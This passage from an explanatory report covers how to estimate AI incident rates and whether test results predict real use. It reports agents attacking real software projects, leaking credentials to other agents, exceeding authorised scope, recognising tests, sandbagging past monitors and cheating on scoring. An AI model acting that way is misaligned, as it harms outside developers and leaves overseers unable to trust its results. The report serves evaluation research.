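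Testers can also estimate the loss before they start. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if they always have the same result. In a scenario with m runs, each run adds its own variance to the total, and each pair of runs adds a further amount in proportion to ρ. The variance comes out 1 + (m−1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent runs, so the effective number of runs is:

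n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

With 10 runs in each of 12 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 120 runs give about as much information as 32 independent runs. If 12 of the 120 contain an incident, the Wilson interval widens from 5.8%–16.7% to roughly 3.6%–24.9%.

Repeating the same scenarios soon stops improving the estimate. With 12 scenarios run 1,000 times each, the effective sample size is still only about 40. Running 120 different scenarios once each would give an effective sample size of 120. A government with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend more of it on new scenarios and less on repeat runs. With only a dozen scenarios, even the clustered standard error is unreliable.

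The 122 runs in July came from just two ranges. The interval of 4.5% to 14.4% is reasonable for predicting what would happen if UK AISI ran the same test again with the same mix of models. For predicting behaviour on other ranges, the 122 runs would provide only about as much evidence as six independent runs if the correlation between runs on the same range were 0.3. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the runs clearly provide much less evidence about hacking tests in general than 122 independent runs would.

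The runs also influenced one another directly. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent leaked its own GitHub login so that others could use it. Some of the ten bad runs may therefore have resulted from others.

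In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. The 8.2% rate is an average over sound and faulty tasks, and separate rates would be more useful. It is also probably a little too low, because the test was stopped early and any agent still working on 28 July had less time to cause an incident.

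UK AISI's alignment researchers later built a broader test, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight models on 100 different simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a chance to attack people who have nothing to do with it. One run in each of 100 scenarios gives a much better estimate of how widespread a behaviour is than 50 runs in each of two.

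They also replayed the July attack. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. It attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

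Three out of 25 is 12%, with a Wilson interval of 4.2% to 30.0%. All 25 samples began from the same moment in the same run, so the interval applies only to what Mythos 5 would do at that moment. Measuring how often Mythos 5 ignores instructions in general would take many different starting points.

### Choosing what to divide by

People know about the 122 runs because something went wrong in them, so 8.2% probably overstates the incident rate across UK AISI's hacking tests. A fairer estimate would also include the uneventful tests. iTnews reports that UK AISI had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts by the time it published its technical report.

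*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, which Anthropic made in two rounds after its models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The first round covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000, and later discovered a fourth in transcripts the first round had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

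The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower than the first because the larger set includes huge numbers of transcripts in which the model was doing something harmless or had no way to reach an outside system. The first rate is a much better estimate of how often a model will break into a real company when a tester connects it to the internet by mistake. Even that estimate is doubtful, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner and so may not be independent.

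Searches can also miss incidents. In the larger search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review could not catch incidents that the first scan had missed. Testers can measure how often a scan misses incidents by planting known ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it finds 80% of them, finding no incidents in 300,000 runs supports an upper bound on the incident rate of 1 in 80,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

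False alarms are a bigger practical problem when incidents are rare. Suppose 300,000 runs contain three real incidents, and an automated scorer wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000. The scorer will raise about 300 false alarms, so counting every flag as an incident would overestimate the rate about a hundredfold. Someone has to check each flagged run, and the budget has to cover that work.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

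Researchers have looked for ways to estimate very low rates without millions of runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formally define the task as estimating the probability that an input drawn at random from a known distribution produces an output with a given yes-or-no property. Counting how often the property occurs in n samples works if the probability is larger than about 1/n. If the probability is far smaller, the count is almost always zero, so counting cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

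One standard remedy is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately oversamples the inputs most likely to cause trouble and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For example, a model might misbehave only when a request contains a certain unusual phrase, and then only 10% of the time. If the phrase appears in 1 request in 10,000, the overall incident rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who sends 1,000 requests containing the phrase will see about 100 incidents. Multiplying that 10% rate by 1/10,000 gives a good estimate of the overall rate from 1,000 runs instead of hundreds of thousands. This works only if the tester already knows which inputs are dangerous and how common they are. If a second dangerous phrase exists that nobody has thought of, the estimate will be too low.

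*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 by breaking one rare event into several common ones. In a simple version of this approach, the tester scores each input by how close it comes to producing the bad output, keeps the top 10%, generates new inputs similar to those, and repeats. If it takes nine rounds to reach inputs that actually produce the output, its probability is about 0.1^9, or 10^-9. With 1,000 inputs a round, that takes 9,000 tries instead of billions.

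Both papers study whether a model will produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its top choice. That event is easy to define, and checking for it takes little compute. An agent's attack on a software project, however, takes hundreds of steps, and it is hard to think of a score that would reliably measure how close a harmless run came to becoming an attack.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with something closer to real misuse. They start from the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A request for dangerous information may fail 999 times and succeed once. They call the share of successes the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast how high it will be for the worst query among a much larger number than they have tested. Their method has four steps:

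1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are (1 query in 100, 1 in 1,000, and so on).
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

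The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. It holds if the tail of the scores has a common shape known as the Gumbel distribution.

A simplified example with two points instead of ten shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in 10^4 tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it falls by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. So the worst query in 100,000 should succeed about once in 49 tries, far more often than any query in the test.

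Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each test prompt, forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

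These are good results for extrapolating a hundredfold, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so such errors often made little practical difference. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

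The paper also forecasts aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query in a deployment succeeds. This probability can be high even if each query is very unlikely to succeed. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 63%. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

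In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the test sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. According to the paper, answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does with open-ended requests.

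Several limits matter for a government programme. The experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test sample, while a popular system handles billions of queries a day. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers change their methods and users find new tasks (whether tests resemble use is a separate problem). The forecasts have no error bars. The method also takes much more computation for agents, since replaying 1,000 scenarios 100 times each requires 100,000 long runs, which is not far from the number needed to count incidents directly.

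### Chains of conditional probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an incident into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies those probabilities together. Nuclear engineers have used it since the 1970s to estimate the likelihood of accidents too rare to count.

The attack on the GitHub project can serve as an example. For harm to occur, an agent has to reach the point of considering an attack on a real project, go ahead with it, get the code past the maintainer, and have people install the code before anyone notices. There is a measurement for the second step. Anthropic restarted the July run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. With invented values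 for the rest, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent considers attacking a real project | 2% | Invented |
| Agent goes ahead | 83% | Anthropic's replays |
| Maintainer approves the code | 5% | Invented |
| People install it before anyone notices | 50% | Invented |
| All four | 0.04%, or about 1 run in 2,400 | Product |

Estimating each step separately takes fewer runs because each step is far more common than the whole incident. If an incident requires four steps, each with a 10% probability once the previous step has happened, its rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who can start runs at each step can estimate that rate from 400 runs, 100 per step, with a standard error of about 60% of the rate. Counting complete incidents would take about 28,000 runs to reach the same standard error.

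The most important inputs are often guesses by experts. For example, nobody has measured how often a tired maintainer approves bad code, which is one of the inputs in the table. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, the final rate could range from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 480. Multiplying a guess by a precise 83% does not make the result precise, but a reader who sees only the final number may think it is.

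Defenders of the method can reply that a decision to release a system already depends on guesses like these, and that writing them down lets other people challenge them. The chain also shows which guess matters most. Here, it would be sensible to study how maintainers respond to malicious code before spending more money on replays. These seem to be good reasons to use the method to decide what to measure and which safeguards to improve, but they do not make the final number reliable enough to show that a system meets a legal limit.

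Multiplying the failure rates of different steps also gives the wrong answer if the failures are linked. Suppose a model's own restraint fails once in 1,000 runs and a monitoring system misses one bad run in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen once in a million runs. If one failure of restraint in ten also gets past the monitor, both happen about once in 10,000 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues give a reason to expect such a link. When Mythos 5 attacked, it often claimed on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. They note Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in an earlier incident, because that kind of reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable. The same mistaken belief can therefore cause both failures.

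A chain also covers only the paths to harm that somebody has thought of. Before the summer of 2026, a risk assessor would probably not have included agents leaving login details on GitHub for other agents to find. If the individual estimates are right, the total for the listed paths is therefore a lower bound on the risk. Direct testing is less limited in this way, since an agent in a realistic test can take a path that nobody had listed. A testing programme needs both methods, and it should add each new kind of incident found in tests to the assessment as another path.

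## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

An incident rate from a test describes the test. Going from "an incident occurs in x% of test runs" to "an incident will occur in x% of uses" takes four premises:

1. The scenarios are representative of real use.
2. The model behaves as it would outside the test.
3. The safeguards match those in use.
4. The version tested is the version released.

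More runs narrow the margin of error, but they don't make any of these premises true. A simulation that UK AISI published in September 2026 is useful for checking the premises, because it produced an alarming figure and the institute explained its method in detail.

### UK AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

After Mythos 5 attacked a real GitHub project in July, UK AISI built a simulation to see whether OpenAI's models would do something similar. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, along with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by a language model, each with a hard hacking challenge. The instructions listed the networks that the tested model was allowed to attack. The public internet was not on the list, but a connection to it seemed to be open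 by accident.

Most runs began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Long-running agents rely on such summaries when they run out of memory, so the testers could use them to simulate a late stage of a long task without running all of it. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers, websites and people, and could rewind a run if it made a mistake. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns.

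Souly and colleagues were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. They counted every run in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to a project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. The article describes these as completed attacks, which is slightly too strong because the count includes attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked.

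The paper does not give the totals behind the percentages. The total is probably about 500 for each of the two newer models, since five runs of 100 scenarios make 500, and 29.2% of 500 is a whole number, 146. The percentages would also fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48.

UK AISI considers it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, as quoted by Help Net Security, but does not say how often this might happen.

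### Scenarios and real use

The 29.2% applies to a model that faces a very hard hacking challenge, has already failed many times and seems to have found an open internet connection. UK AISI chose these conditions because they resembled the summer's incidents, and it gave the model that wrote the scenarios guidance on what tends to provoke the behaviour. Few people use Astra this way. If 1 agent session in 10,000 resembled the scenarios (an invented figure), Astra would attempt such an attack in about 3 sessions in 100,000, before any safeguards. The estimate for real use depends as much on the share of sessions that resemble the scenarios as on the 29.2%, and the simulation does not measure that share.

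Small changes in the wording of instructions also affect a model's behaviour. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had triggered this behaviour most in early testing. It did so in 4 of 49 runs after the testers added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope."

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports results from an earlier version of the simulation. The rate was 60 of 499 runs (12%), but only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI later made the simulation more realistic, among other changes. The two versions may not have counted exactly the same behaviour, but the model's rate has ranged from 0.4% to 52% depending on the scenarios and the instructions.

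The tests also differed from much real use because nobody was supervising. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated the reply as permission. A human supervisor would probably have refused, so the results are a better guide to unsupervised agents than to supervised ones.

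Developers often choose difficult cases for their own tests. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing hard cases is a sensible way to find faults, but it produces higher error rates than ordinary use would.

Narrow scenarios can also make a model look safer than it is. Souly and colleagues tested for one kind of misbehaviour and think it very unlikely that they found every kind that matters. Estimating the total rate of adverse incidents means adding up the rates for many kinds of incident, including some that nobody has tested for.

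### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks to that effect. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Apollo has since found higher rates of evaluation awareness in finished models, though in different tests. It examined GPT-6 Astra in six artificial environments designed to draw out deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that 41.1% of Astra's samples contained signs of evaluation awareness, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The rate was 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the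 model's alignment.

Evaluation awareness seems to be less common when a test resembles ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own employees, 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's showed it. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. However, it is hard to remove every clue that a model is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

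Evaluation awareness can raise or lower an incident rate. A model that expects to be judged may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its targets are fake may attack when it otherwise would not. Souly and colleagues think the second effect may explain some of Astra's attacks. It may also explain part of the gap between Astra and the older models, because Astra remarked on flaws in the simulation more often.

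There are good reasons not to dismiss the attacks on those grounds. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also gave false reasons for calling things fake. In one run, it called a file's 64-character fingerprint synthetic because it had counted only 63 characters. A model that reasons this badly could also mistake a real target for a fake one. According to OpenAI, other companies' models did so in earlier security incidents.

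Testers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects the results by leaving out the runs in which it showed that awareness. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the tasks on which either model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer, so the awareness that OpenAI could detect does not explain Astra's better result.

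A model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than earlier models' did. UK AISI's tools also sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation. The measured rates of evaluation awareness are therefore probably too low.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also deliberately score below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. If a model has learned that high scores lead to restrictions, or if someone has trained it to fail certain tasks, a low score may be a poor measure of what it can do.

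When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This shows that detection is unreliable, but not that Astra underperforms unasked. OpenAI adds that a tester who sees only a model's actions will struggle to tell a deliberate failure from a lack of ability, which is one reason access to the model's reasoning matters.

UK AISI was already concerned about this in October 2024, when it published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It described techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, including better prompts, better tools and additional training on similar tasks. If a little extra training greatly improves a model's score, the model may have been able to do the task all along. The institute has since compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. For now, a high score is much stronger evidence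 of ability than a low score is of inability.

### Safeguards and defenders

UK AISI switched off Astra's filters against hacking, as it had in July. It thinks the filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour it saw. If they stopped 95% of the attempts (an invented figure), the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5%. Someone would have to measure the real figure for this kind of attack, because a filter that catches malicious requests from users may be worse at catching an agent that exceeds its permitted scope during a legitimate task.

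A correction that works for one model may also be wrong for another. In simulated office work, OpenAI compared its models with and without a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A tester who assumed from Sol's results that the policy halves the rate would have overestimated its benefit for Astra.

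For some uses, a test without filters is the realistic one. The break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on the GitHub project both happened during such tests. The 29.2% is therefore more relevant to the safety of testing than to the safety of ChatGPT.

The target's defences matter as well. In December 2026 UK AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

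A real company might have resisted the models better than the test network did. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and one of Windows' built-in defences was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A 100% success rate in the test could therefore greatly overstate the AI's chances against a bank with a good security team,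 but be about right for a firm with old, unmonitored servers.

### Versions and products

Before release, assessors usually test a version that is not quite final. Apollo, for example, tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. It is hard to know whether the remaining changes matter without repeating some of the tests. OpenAI also updates models after release, and cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

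A new version with a similar name can behave differently enough to change a release decision. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A pass for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra without testing it.

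A developer can change a product without changing the model it runs on. In late September OpenAI added an appendix to its system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to go wrong than one that answers a single request. In 2024 AISI suggested testing again after major updates, when a developer connects new tools to a model, and when outsiders find new ways to draw out more of its capabilities. A government programme could do this by recording the exact version it tested and rerunning a small part of the test on the released product.

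### Replaying real usage

The most direct way to make scenarios representative is to take them from real use. In 2024, AISI suggested that testers take prompts from recorded conversations with the kind of user they were worried about. It has since studied 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform. Such data could help testers decide how much weight to give each scenario.

OpenAI goes further with what it calls deployment simulation. It applied the method to ChatGPT conversations and internal traffic for its GPT-5.6 models. For Astra, it used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace.

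A monitor then graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). One of Astra's flags was for changing a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production. Astra's rate in this test is more than 400 times lower than in UK AISI's simulation. The two tests counted different things, but the gap also shows how much the measured rate depends on whether testers choose ordinary or provocative tasks.

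To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed a model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. The model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. Perfect imitations would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulations were good but still distinguishable from real runs.

This method seems to be the best available basis for estimating a rate in ordinary use, but OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. The tasks are ones that people gave to earlier models, and people may trust a more capable model with longer and riskier work. Because only the last turn is new, the method can miss problems that build up from the model's own earlier choices.

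### Checking forecasts after release

A forecast of this kind should be checked against what happens once people use the model. In the one comparison between simulation and production in the Astra system card, OpenAI measured how often models reasoned about how someone would grade, reward or monitor them, and found almost identical rates in the two settings. This is encouraging evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it does not test the most important forecast, the rate of serious misbehaviour. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the finding that remarks about being in a test were several times as common in the simulation as in the original traffic, although the mixture of models in that traffic may explain some of the difference.

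A developer could check its forecast fairly simply. Before release, it would publish the forecast, such as serious flags on 0.063% of tasks. Afterwards, it would run the same monitor on a random sample of real tasks. The forecast implies about 630 flags in a million tasks. If the monitor raised 1,900, the simulation would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about three, and the developer could correct its next forecast. To learn why, it would also have to compare the kinds of task in the simulation and the sample, since users might have been asking for riskier work.

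OpenAI should have the data to check forecasts of behaviour in use. When it released Astra, it began monitoring all external use of the model with tools, so it can count both flags and tasks. People would still have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged tasks, because a monitor that misses the same behaviour before and after release would make a bad forecast look accurate.

### Floors, ceilings and rankings

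When a model passes a capability test, the result usually shows the minimum it can do. UK AISI described the Zero Energy results this way, according to Engadget, and better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve them. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not establish the limit of its capabilities. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

A propensity rate can be a lower bound on one quantity and an upper bound on another. Some runs of the Astra simulation ended while the model was still stuck at an early stage of the attack, so 29.2% is a lower bound on the rate in longer runs of the same test. It is almost certainly an upper bound on how often Astra attempts this particular attack in ordinary use with the filters on.

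The rate of misbehaviour in a test is generally an upper limit on the rate in use only if the scenarios are at least as provocative as real use, the safeguards in use are at least as strong as those in the test, and the model is not behaving better because it suspects a test. A rate of zero is therefore not an upper limit if the model recognised the test half the time. Low rates may also reflect obstacles in the test rather than the model's restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when models held back from attacking, their stated reasons included practical barriers as well as scope and harm. A model that gave up because of a barrier might attack if the barrier were absent.

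When neither a floor nor a ceiling is available, testers may still hope to rank models, since two models in the same test face the same artificial conditions. But the rankings of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol conflict:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: supply-chain attack in a simulated hacking challenge | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: attack on a planted target during a hacking challenge | 0% | 55.4% |
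| OpenAI: harmful outcome in simulated office work, without the approval policy | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI: serious flag on a replayed coding task | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Apollo Research: false data labels in a simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |

The first two tests are the most puzzling, because both give a model a very hard hacking challenge and check whether it attacks something else. One difference is that OpenAI planted its target inside the test's own infrastructure, while the models in UK AISI's test attacked open-source projects on a simulated internet. Astra may have learned to leave the first kind of target alone but not the second.

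The choice of scenarios can also favour one model. OpenAI developed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The company says it did not build training tasks to match the test, but a test inspired by an older model's failures will tend to make a newer model look better. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where older models do worse partly because the prompts were designed to beat them.

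The testers' software can have a similar effect. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic conceded that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks that used external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

It is therefore safest to apply a ranking only to the kind of scenario tested, and the ranking is more convincing if it also holds in other people's tests or in real events. Mythos 5's ranking has some such support. The model accounted for most of the bad runs on the live internet in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues later found that it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than the other models they tested. But they modelled their scenarios on the July attack, which makes the agreement less impressive.

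## Standardised tests and blind tests

S. 2938 calls for "standardized" testing and for "blind model evaluations", but defines neither. A standardised test holds the same conditions fixed for every system, so that a difference in results comes from the systems and not from the way somebody tested them. For an AI model, testers have to fix six things:

- the tasks;
- the harness, which is the software around the model, including its tools and memory;
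- the budget of computing, time or money;
- the number of attempts;
- the scoring rules;
- what the testers report.

A blind test withholds a relevant fact from someone who could bias the result.

### Harness, budget and attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harnesses, both published on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

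| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

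Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

Using the same reasoning setting for every run does not hold spending constant. In the Standard harness, the run at the highest setting was the cheapest of the six. If the testers had instead limited each run to $30,000, only that run would have finished.

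OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

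OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its products use. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. OpenAI has the better argument when the goal is to estimate how likely an incident is in real use, because people will use the model with its memory switched on. The wording of S. 2938 also slightly favours OpenAI's position, because the bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", and a model inside a product is a program.

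A developer who chooses the harness could choose one that makes its model look safe. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, which seems the right solution, though readers may ignore the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

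The number of attempts can matter as much. A model that solves a problem in 10% of tries will solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. The 10% figure is more useful to a customer who wants reliable work, while the 65% figure is more useful to anyone worried about an attacker who can keep trying. Readers can't learn much from either figure unless the report gives the number of tries.

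### Scoring rules and faulty tests

METR (2026) ran into a scoring problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with those runs:

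| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative ones. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

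METR's usual rule at least has the advantage that METR adopted it before seeing the results. But under this rule, a model that breaks a test's rules more often gets a lower capability score and so looks less dangerous. This is awkward for a government interested in incidents, because S. 2938 counts breaking the operators' rules as a loss-of-control scenario. A report should therefore give the share of runs with cheating next to the score, whichever rule it uses.

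Standardised tests can contain errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automated checks that decide whether a model has fixed each one. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly, but not in the way the checks expect, might therefore score only about 84%. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Progress may have seemed to slow partly because models were approaching the highest score they could legitimately reach.

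The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the flaws worse, because a model that has memorised the original programmer's fix will pass a check written around that fix, while a model that produces a different correct fix may fail. Standardising the test doesn't help, because everyone who runs it the same way gets the same wrong result.

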